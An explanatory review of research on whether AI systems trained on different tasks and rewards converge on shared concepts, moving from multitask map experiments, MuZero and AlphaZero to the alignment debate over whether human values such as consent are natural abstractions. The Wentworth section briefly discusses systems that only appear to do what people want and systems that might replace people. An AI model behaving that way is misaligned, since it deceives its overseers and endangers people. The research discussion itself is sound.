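The most direct test of the multitask scaling hypothesis so far is an experiment by Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. The world of this experiment is a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random number as its name, and the models never see any coordinates. They see only questions and answers from up to seven tasks:

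| Task | What the model has to give |
|---|---|
| Distance | The distance between two cities |
| Triangle area | The area of the triangle between three cities |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form |
| Compass | The direction from one city to another |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group of others |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline through several cities |
| Crossing | Whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross |

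The models differed only in the tasks they were trained on. All were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with the same design and loss. They learned to predict each line of text, both question and answer, one character at a time.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a smooth surface, and the compass task separate clusters. At the layer Park examined most closely, the CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and even models trained on the same task from different random starting weights could differ considerably. Models could not learn the crossing task on its own. Those trained on any one of the other six tasks performed well, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from each of them. These models therefore all encoded where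 the cities were, but differed in which cities they represented as similar.

Models trained on two tasks were much more alike than models trained on one. The average CKA between models with no task in common rose to about 0.85, and every pair of two-task models in Park's main comparison scored above 0.84. Models trained on the same two tasks from different starting weights scored at least 0.89, so changing both tasks made only slightly more difference than changing the starting weights. A third task added little in the later layers, though one earlier layer kept improving. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities so regularly that its main directions of variation formed a recognizable world map.

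The crossing task became learnable when the model was trained on it together with any other task. Park suggests that the other task teaches the model where the cities are, and the model can then use those positions for crossing. If so, a system that could never learn a concept from one task might still use it in that task after learning it from another.

This is good evidence that the remaining solutions resemble each other, which the argument about shrinking sets left open. Park compared models of one size at fixed layers, so the inflation of CKA described earlier is less of a concern. The representations had also settled early in training, so the single-task models hadn't stopped too soon. However, some of the effect could come from more varied data. Each task came with a million different lines, so a two-task model saw twice as many different lines as a single-task one, although all models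 trained on 42 million lines in total.

The larger limitation is that all seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates. Training on a single task already favors learning both, and adding tasks mainly changes how the model arranges them. No task involves a city's population, for example, so the experiment can't show whether models would learn a feature that only some tasks require. Because the experiment also uses the same loss throughout and a small map, it provides little evidence about whether a contrastive learner and a next-character predictor would converge on the same map.

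### A hundred new cities

Park then tested whether the seven-task model could add new cities to its map. Park placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean and trained the model further on 100,000 questions about them from one task, plus a smaller number of old questions to keep it from forgetting. If the model used one map for every task, learning a city's location from questions about angles should also let it answer questions about distance, area and direction.

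This worked for some tasks. Training on angles improved the model's answers about Atlantis on all the other tasks, but training on distances improved only its answers about distances. Park had expected training on two tasks to work as well as training on the better one alone, but combinations that included distance often did worse. In those cases, adding correct information about distances made the model less able to use what it had learned from the other task.

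The reason lies in where the model stored the new cities. Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the cities of Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the extra training had included distance as when it hadn't, because the new cities lay off the shared map, in directions the probe didn't measure. A model trained on Atlantis from the start located its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the middle of an ocean wasn't the problem. Lack of capacity is also an unlikely explanation, since a model with about four times as many weights had the same difficulty with distance.

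The models trained only on distance were also the least similar to the other single-task models. The CKA between two single-task models partly predicted how well extra training on one task would carry over to the other, even in a model that had already learned all seven tasks together. Park hypothesizes that training on distance changes the weights in ways that bypass the shared map, but the evidence is correlational and the mechanism is unknown.

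So even if broad training gives a system a concept that it shares across tasks, later training may not extend that concept consistently. Suppose the hospital starts accepting consent by video call and trains its scheduling system on this change using only examples of booking times. The system could learn to book these patients correctly but still not treat the video call as consent when deciding whether to share their records.

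### More tasks with less convergence

The result is less encouraging in a richer mathematical world. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (October 2026), Meng, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. One task is to count the descents, the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The ordering [3, 1, 4, 2] has two. Other tasks are to count cycles or find the longest increasing sequence.

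Pairs of models trained on one property each had an average CKA of 0.14 if their properties were mathematically related and 0.09 if they weren't. Pairs trained on four properties each, with none in common, averaged between 0.27 and 0.36, which is higher but still far below Park's 0.85 with only two tasks. This is probably because two numbers describe a city completely, while an ordering of 30 numbers has too many independent features for four properties to cover, so each group of four leaves out different ones.

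Meng and colleagues also found similarities between models that don't show up when both receive the same input. The number of descents in an ordering equals the number of recoils in its inverse. Giving an ordering to the descents model and its inverse to the recoils model made their representations more alike. Translating the input correctly raised CKA for all eight related pairs they tested. So two models can process information in similar ways while representing the same input differently.

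Adding tasks also made properties that the models had never trained on easier to read from their representations. A linear probe explained about 21% of the variation in these properties after training on one task and about 30% after 16. But it explained 21.5% with an untrained network, so training on one task added nothing and training on 16 added fairly little. In a similar experiment with integers, the figure rose from 20% to 37% for transformers, but another type of network did not show this trend.

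Which tasks a model had trained on could matter more than how many. Meng and colleagues gave their integer models 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one from a number. A model that had trained on eight tasks, including adding one, then got 72% of the answers right, compared with 17% without the adding-one task. A model that had trained on 16 tasks, including adding one, got only 21% right, partly because the same amount of training was divided among twice as many tasks. Doubling the training raised this to 36%, still only half the score with eight tasks.

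The form of training also matters. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, derived thousands of tasks, such as recognizing fabric items or small animals, from the features of a CLIP model. They adapted the representations of four vision models to these tasks in two ways. In ordinary multitask training, the model had a separate readout for each task. In meta-learning, it received a sequence of pictures with feedback and had to infer the task from them.

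In most comparisons, the representations from meta-learning better predicted people's choices, including which of three pictures they picked as the odd one out. They also better predicted activity in the brain's higher visual areas. Since both methods used the same tasks, the number of tasks can't explain the difference. For predicting human choices, tasks based on textures and object parts generally helped less than tasks based on whole concepts. But CLIP learned from captions people wrote, so the tasks that worked best already reflected human concepts to some extent.

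### Next-word prediction as many tasks

Language models learn to predict many kinds of text, from recipes to court judgments. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, calls next-word prediction on a large dataset "massively multi-task learning". If predicting each kind of text counts as a separate task, every language model has trained on far more tasks than any model in Park's experiment.

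The formula for the next token makes this more precise. With $\lambda(x)$ as the vector of the context and $\gamma(y)$ as the vector of a possible next token, as before, the model's preference for token $y$ over token $y'$ is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y \mid x)}{\Pr(y' \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^{\top}\big(\gamma(y) - \gamma(y')\big)$$

Every pair of tokens therefore works like one of the linear tasks above, with $\gamma(y) - \gamma(y')$ as its weight vector. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives far more of these tasks than $\lambda(x)$ has dimensions, so their weight vectors normally span the whole space. Two models that give the same probabilities in every context must then have context vectors that differ only by a linear map. Vafidis and colleagues credit a result of this kind to Roeder and others.

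But two models related by a linear map can still differ in which cases they represent as most alike, as in the earlier example of stretched vectors. The argument also applies only to distinctions that affect the next word. If two contexts always lead to the same next-word probabilities, $\lambda(x)$ can be the same for both.

Rare tasks are also a problem, because they barely affect overall accuracy. Wei writes a language model's overall accuracy as a weighted sum of its accuracies on different tasks, and gives one task a weight of 0.002. Going from 50% to 100% accuracy on that task would raise overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Wei expects larger models to learn more of this rare material because they have room for it. That fits the world-first view, but it also means a small model might never learn a distinction that matters only in unusual cases.

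McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression*, instead treat next-word prediction over internet text as a single problem. They argue that the pressures of this problem shape the strategies language models adopt and help predict where the models will fail. This is compatible with Wei's view. Having many tasks inside one objective doesn't remove that objective's influence, because a model that has to learn about mathematics, medicine and law still learns all of them by predicting what people write, and it gets the most practice on what people write most often.

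### Which tasks would require the concept of consent

For consent, then, the number of tasks matters less than whether any of them requires the concept. A task requires it if two cases that differ only in whether the patient consented have different correct answers. Predicting how long an operation will take, choosing a room and assigning staff don't meet this condition. A hospital could train its system on a thousand such tasks, and consent would still be in the same position as weight in the example of the eight objects.

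Predicting some text requires a model to distinguish valid consent from invalid consent. Suppose a court report says that a patient signed the form an hour after receiving a strong sedative, and the next sentence begins "The consent was therefore ...". A model that predicts "invalid" here and "valid" when the patient signed before the sedative has to represent something about the order of events. If it also has to predict rulings about threats, misleading advice and patients too young to decide, a simple cue such as the word "sedative" won't be enough. Training on many different disputes about consent should therefore help the model learn the distinction more than training on many unrelated tasks. The model could still combine several cues that work for the usual disputes and fail on a new one.

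A system that learns to act might need to understand its surroundings even without such text. *General agents contain world models* proves that any agent that can reach a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The scheduling system's model would have to include consent only if consent affected what happened next. In a hospital where staff always go ahead once they have a signature, valid and invalid signatures would lead to the same events, however many goals the system had.

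## What agents trained on reward keep and discard

If the training objective determines which concepts a network learns, the effect should be strongest in agents that learn only from reward. These agents get no labels or captions, and their loss doesn't require them to reconstruct anything. For example, if a hospital's scheduling system earns reward for every finished operation and staff accept any signature on a consent form, the system earns the same reward whether or not the patient was sedated when signing.

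### When two states can become one

Many agents learn an internal model of their environment and use it to predict where each action would lead. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model needs to be. Let $\pi$ be a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and let $v$ be a function that gives each state a value, usually the reward the agent expects from there on. One step of planning computes

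$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both, for every policy and function in the sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model.

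For example, let the scheduling system's world have four states: no signature, a free signature, a signature under sedation, and a finished operation. While there is no signature, the system can wait or ask the patient to sign. Asking leads to a free signature 75% of the time and to a sedated one 25% of the time. After either signature the operation goes ahead, and the system earns a reward of 1. Both signed states are then worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, asking for a signature is worth

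$$0.9 \times (0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1) = 0.9$$

A model in which every patient signs freely also gives 0.9, as does one in which every patient signs under sedation. The agent can even merge the two signed states without losing any reward.

Now suppose that operating on a patient who signed under sedation leads to a lawsuit, so the reward is −1 instead of 1. The true value of asking falls to $0.9 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.45$, while the model with only free signatures still gives 0.9. If the agent merged the two signed states, it would have to give them the same value and would be wrong about at least one. So the model has to include the distinction as soon as the reward depends on it.

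Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it. With four states and two actions, four independent functions are enough to leave only the true transition probabilities, provided the policies together try both actions in every state. This is much like the multitask scaling hypothesis, with rewards in place of tasks. It also has the same limitation, since adding rewards that ignore sedation doesn't rule out models that ignore it too.

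Value equivalence allows an agent to discard a distinction but doesn't force it to, because the true model is always among the acceptable ones. Limited capacity might force it to, since a small network that uses capacity to predict sedation has less left for what earns reward. On small problems such as balancing a pole, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

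### What MuZero's model predicts

The best-known practical case is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. MuZero turns the current screen or board into a vector. From this vector and a possible action, it predicts the next vector and the reward, and it can repeat this for several imagined steps. At each step it also predicts the state's value and which actions are promising. Training compares these predictions with what happened in a real game and lowers

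$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k}\big[\ell_r(k) + \ell_v(k) + \ell_\pi(k)\big]$$

where the three terms are the errors in the predicted reward, value and choice of action $k$ steps ahead. No term compares the imagined vector with the next screen. As the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model can be bad at reconstructing pixels and still be good for making decisions.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate these models are. They trained 30 agents each on a pole-balancing task and a simulated moon landing, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models almost perfectly predicted the reward that the agent's own behaviour would earn a step or two ahead. Errors grew as the models predicted further ahead, and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. When the agents searched their models without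 guidance from their learned preferences about actions, planning failed completely in the moon landing and in Breakout.

MuZero's models therefore don't achieve value equivalence in general, although training aims for something close to it. They are reliable mainly for the actions the agent usually takes. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found a similar decline in pictures decoded from the imagined vectors. In Go and the simpler board game Gomoku, the boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred after 20. The Atari screens also tended to blur.

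What an agent learns thus depends on its behaviour as well as on the reward. A scheduling system that always books an operation once a sedated patient has signed gets no data on what happens if it waits until the sedative wears off. Its model could therefore be badly wrong about the effects of waiting, even if waiting would lead to fewer complaints and a higher reward.

### What competence at many goals requires

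An agent that can pursue many different goals needs to know more about its environment than an agent with one reward. *General agents contain world models* proves how much more under certain conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent must observe the state fully, and there must be a route from every state to every other. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone are enough to estimate any transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

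$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a new patient arrives after every operation, so that the four states keep recurring. The agent's first action commits it to betting either that at most $k$ of the next 100 signatures will be free or that more than $k$ will be. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so it bets on more than $k$ when $k$ is 50 and on at most $k$ when $k$ is 90. It switches near 75, which shows that it has learned the 75% probability.

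With $n = 501$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for a probability of 0.75 is at most about 0.03. For an event that happens one time in a thousand, the bound is about 0.002, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. The theorem also excludes agents that care only about the next step. The paper proves that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities through its choices.

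The theorem is consistent with the example of the agent that merges free and sedated signatures. The bets involve free signatures, so an agent that can win them must already distinguish free signatures from sedated ones. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, such goals add functions that give the two states different values. The theorem therefore shows that a competent agent has learned how the world behaves in the detail its goals require, but an agent whose goals never involve sedation may not learn about it.

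*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem, proving a similar result for agents that act partly at random and observe only part of the state. But the goals must still refer to the true state. If they refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a system whose goal is to have a signed form on file could be optimal without knowing whether the patient was sedated or alert, if the forms look identical.

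In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that real agents are competent enough for the original theorem to apply. They prove that an imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and its goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore give guarantees for individual transitions. An agent that does well on goals that depend on a transition must estimate that transition's probability accurately, but it can be completely wrong about transitions its successful plans don't use. The original paper's experiment is somewhat more encouraging. The models recovered from its agents' choices in a 20-state environment were accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

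The theorem also doesn't show how the agent stores or uses this knowledge. Even if someone can extract a distinction by asking the agent thousands of questions, it need not appear as a separate direction in the agent's vectors or make the agent treat similar cases alike.

### Chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), researchers including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik tested whether it had still learned human chess concepts. They gave the network positions from human games and trained linear probes on its vectors at each layer to predict concepts that programmers had written as formulas. Many of these concepts, including king safety and how freely the pieces can move, came from Stockfish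 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

A probe might compute a concept itself rather than read it from the network, so they also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets. Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the board. After 64,000 training steps, probes on the tenth and later layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Early in training, they explained very little. In a second training run, the network learned the concepts in much the same way.

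The match wasn't complete. Late in training, Stockfish's assessment of material (roughly the worth of each side's pieces) became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. Earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games had suggested that it valued material differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues note that probes show only a correlation, so the network may not use the concepts in the form that the probes detect.

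This is strong evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human data, which the shared-data version of the training-first view would not predict. It is weaker evidence that the objective doesn't matter, because human players also try to win. King safety is useful to anyone trying to win at chess, whether they learned from books or self-play. But good sportsmanship doesn't affect who wins when a program plays itself, so AlphaZero's training did not reward learning it.

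In a later study, AlphaZero's own concepts were the starting point. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in its vectors that correspond to plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. They kept only directions that contained information missing from the vectors for human games and that helped another network learn from examples. Then they turned these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

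| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the gains ranged from one puzzle to five. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but chose another. The version published in 2025 presents the study as showing that people can learn concepts from a machine, which seems fair for some of the concepts. One grandmaster went from none to two out of four on a concept that combines restricting the opponent with improving one's own pieces. For another concept, about using extra space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move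 before the lesson but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe most of these concepts as unusual combinations of known ideas, and suggest that people have stronger prior beliefs than AlphaZero does about which ideas matter in which positions. For example, people tend to bring the king to safety as soon as possible, while AlphaZero may put space and active pieces first. So AlphaZero and human players may share many concepts but differ in how much weight they give each one, even though both are trying to win.

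### World models with the same prediction task

Agents can also learn a world model by predicting what they will see next, rather than predicting only reward. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues tested whether such models converge. They used a ResNet, which is an older type of network that uses convolutions, and three other vision networks that had learned in different ways. DINOv2 had learned by matching views of images, SigLIP from captions, and a masked autoencoder by reconstruction. The researchers froze each network and trained a predictor on top of it to produce the network's vectors for the next frame, given past frames and actions. The five simulated tasks included navigating a maze and handling a rope.

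The researchers compared each predictor's nearest neighbours with those of a reference predictor based on DINOv2. In most tasks, the predictors based on SigLIP and the masked autoencoder became more like the reference during training. Their agreement with the reference usually fell below the agreement between the frozen vision networks after one pass through the data, then often rose again. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks during this rise, so they did not simply inherit the similarity from those networks.

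The ResNet predictor stayed the least similar to the others throughout, but in the maze it reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than predictors based on three larger versions of DINOv2 (72–74%). So a world model could be useful for planning without converging on the structure that the other models shared.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks as adapters. The combined models succeeded in 72–90% of maze trials. In a harder task with a wall, combinations of the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors still succeeded about 62–64% of the time, but those that used the first three layers of the masked autoencoder's predictor almost always failed. Because the adapters were nonlinear, even the successes are weaker evidence than Cheng and colleagues' transfers between language models, which needed only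 a rotation.

These results support convergence across different starting points, but all the predictors had the same training task, and none learned from reward. It is still unclear whether a MuZero-style model and a model trained to predict the next frame would converge, and value equivalence suggests they needn't match on anything that doesn't affect reward.

### Rewarding a model that has already read about consent

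Unlike AlphaZero, language models have already learned many distinctions from pretraining when reward training begins, including some that the reward ignores. This raises the question of whether reward training adds concepts, removes them, or changes how much weight the model gives to those it has.

Reward can only reinforce what a model does at least occasionally, which is an obstacle to adding concepts. If a model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studied this problem in a controlled setting where models generate simple sequences. With the usual sparse reward, training couldn't take the models beyond their initial limits, but with an accurate reward that gave frequent feedback, they learned behaviours that the base model almost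 never produced.

This contradicts the popular view that reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a language model already has. However, the usual kind of reward will probably strengthen existing behaviour much more than create new behaviour. The experiment measured the models' outputs, and a new behaviour could come from combining old concepts in a new way, so researchers also have to compare the models' internal features.

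One tool for this is a sparse crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for two models at once. For an input $x$, it reconstructs the vector of model $i$ as

$$\hat{a}^{(i)}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{(i)}$$

plus a constant, where $f_j(x)$ is how active feature $j$ is and $d_j^{(i)}$ is the direction that stands for it in model $i$. Few features are active at once, and each of them ideally corresponds to something a person can interpret. If a feature has a long direction in the chat model and almost none in the base model, chat training may have added it. The reverse pattern would suggest that training removed it. When a feature has a direction in both models but a much longer one in one of them, training has probably changed how strongly the model represents an existing concept.

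The tool can also show differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion weights. An earlier type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it. The crosscoder had often used different features for the same information in the two models, which made one of those features look new. A corrected version, which directly limits the number of active features, found far fewer chat-only features, and most of these were genuine.

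Chat training therefore seems to add some features, but earlier comparisons overestimated how many. Even a genuine chat-only feature may not be a new concept in the sense that matters here. It could combine distinctions the base model already represents, or represent something about the chat format, such as whose turn it is to speak. Chat training also usually combines reward with imitation of example answers, so these features don't show what reward alone adds.

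*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare tuned models with their base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows the features of a fixed dictionary through training to distinguish features that strengthen or weaken from new ones. A fixed dictionary makes it easy to compare the same feature at different times, but it may have no entry for a feature that appears only later.

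The main effect of ordinary reward training is most likely to reweight features the model already has, with chat training as a whole adding some new ones. There is much less evidence about removal. A feature that doesn't activate on the test prompts may still activate on others, so its absence from a comparison doesn't prove that the model has lost it.

For the hospital, this makes a pretrained language model a better starting point than an agent that learns from reward alone, although only direct tests of moral concepts can show whether they survive post-training. If the language model already distinguishes a signature given freely from one given under sedation, a reward for finished operations teaches it to book both patients but creates no particular pressure to erase the distinction. If the hospital later penalized operations without valid consent, the model would mainly have to learn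 to act on the distinction again, as long as it still sometimes did not book the sedated patient. An agent that had merged the two cases would first have to learn to tell them apart.

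## Whether human values are the kind of concept that different learners share

Most of the evidence so far concerns objects, cities, molecules and chess positions. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that consent is the same kind of concept as dog or king safety. People working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) began debating this before most of the experiments were done, and the debate has relied mainly on argument.

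### Alignment by default

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asked whether an AI system could end up acting on human values without any change in how developers work. The argument starts with a perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people. It predicts everything they do, so it contains all there is to know about their values. But no variable in it stands for those values, so nobody could pick them out and make them the system's goal. The system therefore needs a simple representation of human values, such as a single direction in its vectors, as well as accurate predictions.

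A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree", yet networks that learn without labels often have a neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that is relevant far away and leaves out details whose effects are lost in noise. Temperature summarizes a gas in the same way.

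Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction, even though they seem a poor candidate because evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb. A tree is also a jumble, but "tree" is still a useful summary. "Human" is a useful summary too, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained to predict will form a simple representation of human values.

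The next step is to train the system on human feedback. Feedback is only a proxy for what people value, since raters make mistakes and can be fooled. But if a system already represents human values, using them might be the easiest way to predict the feedback, and so they might become its goal. This requires feedback good enough to point to human values, but too noisy for the system to work out how the raters behave. Wentworth doubts that both conditions can be met for most training objectives, though developers might manage it by trial and error. He put the chance of success at this step at 10–20%, and expected the main failure to be a system that only looks as if it does what people want. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He halved the overall figure for the long run, when AI systems would have to align their own successors.

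The comparison with branching patterns is the weakest step. An observer can see how a tree branches but has to infer values from behaviour, which also reflects habits, mistakes and lack of money. Wentworth later said that the 70% applied to a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He raised that figure to at least 85% but was less certain that values themselves are natural.

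### Values from one evolutionary history

The best-known argument on the other side is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, points out that natural selection favours only the spread of an organism's genes, but did not produce people who care about that. Earlier animals could not foresee that eating sugary food in autumn would help them survive the winter and have offspring the next summer. They instead evolved separate rewards for many things that usually went with having descendants, such as sweet food, sex, status and curiosity. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". People still want these things when they no longer serve the original purpose, as when they have sex using birth control.

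If so, the content of human values depends on accidents, such as which foods were scarce and which signals a simple brain could detect. Yudkowsky added in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing just one part of human values could ruin the result. His example is a mind with nearly all of them except boredom, which might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Boredom is useful to any learner, because a learner that never tries anything new will miss better options. But humans also want novelty for its own sake, whereas Yudkowsky argues that most goal-directed systems would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found.

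This argument strongly supports the claim that other minds won't want what people want, but it is weaker support for the claim that they won't share human concepts, because a system could represent human boredom without ever being bored. Still, the more accidental details a concept has, the more a learner needs data about people to acquire it, since details such as the human taste for novelty can't be worked out from physics alone.

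### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that an AI system does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth agrees that the outlook is terrible if Yudkowsky is right. A system that can't represent a human concept faithfully can't follow instructions that use it. Even a system that wanted to keep humans around would protect whatever fitted its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that takes fewer resources. In a less extreme case, the human concept could be translated into the system's terms, but the translation would be so long that developers would need great precision to convey it. Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky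 is basically right about this.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than his earlier statement. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI system. He expects bigger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the biggest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand": a system that never experiences effort might have no such category, or might instead have several categories for how well different methods work on a problem. He considers human values heavily reflective because so many of them concern people's own feelings and control over their lives.

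This applies to informed consent, which requires an explanation that the patient can understand. A system that judged explanations by whether it could understand them itself would approve a forty-page summary of the medical literature, even if the patient could not understand it.

But to the system, what a patient finds hard is simply a fact about the patient. One commenter pointed out that a person could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy to understand without using introspection. Another argued that predicting anything closely tied to human behaviour also depends on what goes on inside people, so an efficient model of it should represent people's values fairly explicitly. These replies work well for systems that have to predict people, but they don't help with a system that has no need to, or one that uses its own mind as a stand-in for the patient's.

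The commenters also disagreed about which concepts are reflective. One listed marriage as non-reflective. Another objected that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while most other people would say they had.

### Whether values form a natural category

The debate often conflates three claims. The first is that human values themselves form a natural category. The second is that people build their values from natural categories, such as person, pain and promise. The third is that any good predictor of people must represent what they value. Some of these claims depend on the training objective much more than others.

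If human values were a natural category in the full sense, the training objective would hardly matter, and even crude alignment methods might work. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's research, says this would require "an especially fortunate world".

One difficulty is that a category is natural only relative to some body of data. Modern people's values are probably a prominent pattern in data about them, but would not stand out in data about rocks or wild animals, and a learner with data only about medieval Europe would form a different idea of what people value. Learners with different data might still come to share a concept. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but picks it up from a few examples, and Chan and colleagues describe the hypothesis as allowing for this. But people who know each other's customs well still disagree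 about what is fair, which rarely happens with snow once people have seen it. Wentworth has named cultural differences as his main reason for doubting that values are natural.

A related argument is that many moralities fit the same facts. Suppose two patients need the only free operating theatre. One is sicker and the other has waited longer. Two systems could agree on every fact about both patients and on everything that will happen to them, yet one could call it fair to treat the sicker patient first and the other to go by the waiting list. More data will show which rule the hospital follows, but it won't settle which rule is fair.

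The argument would fail if there were moral facts that any capable mind could discover, as it might discover electrons. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what follows for alignment from philosophical arguments that challenge values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. If evolution would have given people their values whether or not those values were correct, then people's holding them is little reason to expect other minds to discover the same ones.

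The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has suggested that there could also be too many natural categories close to human values. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more learning algorithms favour it and the more simply it fits into efficient models of the world, and AI systems should end up with the most natural version. However, the most natural version need not be the one people would choose. For example, for a system that reads hospital records, the most natural concept close to consent may well be a signed form.

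### Whether people build their values from natural categories

It is more plausible that different learners share the ingredients of human values than that they share the concept of human values as a whole. Almost any system that operates among people needs the concept of a person, whether it drives cars or assigns hospital beds. Pain and promises matter to fewer tasks. A system that predicts how long patients take to recover from surgery may have to represent pain, because pain affects recovery, but it can ignore promises. Whether learners share these ingredients therefore depends partly on the training objective, and more so for some ingredients than for others.

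Two systems can also represent the same properties but combine them into different concepts. Suppose both represent whether a patient is an adult, informed, free from sedation and free from pressure. These four yes-or-no properties give 16 kinds of case, and there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, ways to sort them into valid and invalid consent, only one of which the hospital wants.

But shared ingredients make the right sorting easy to communicate. If the system already has concepts for all four properties, the instruction "valid only if all four hold" is enough. Otherwise, developers have to describe the concept in whatever terms the system has, and that description can fail as the ancient definition of a human as a featherless biped does, by also covering a plucked chicken. How easily developers can communicate consent depends largely on whether the system shares the concepts "informed" and "free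 from pressure", both of which are reflective in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Whether predicting people requires representing their values

The post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* makes the case for the remaining claim by considering a model trained to predict the whole internet. People constantly write about betrayal, autonomy and fairness, and these concepts also explain much of what people do when they don't mention them. It is hard to think of a simpler set of concepts that would predict so much human behaviour. The model would therefore learn "betrayal" for the same reason it learns "tree", because both concepts help it predict text. The post claims only that the model will learn these concepts about as fuzzily as people do, not that the concepts are precise.

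This is the most convincing of the three claims, but it holds only for learners rewarded in training for predicting people. A concept of sportsmanship would not have helped AlphaZero win, and a concept of consent would not help an agent rewarded for the number of operations it schedules to completion if staff accept any signature. Whether a learner shares human value concepts therefore also depends on its training objective. Language models probably have value-relevant concepts because they are trained to predict what people write.

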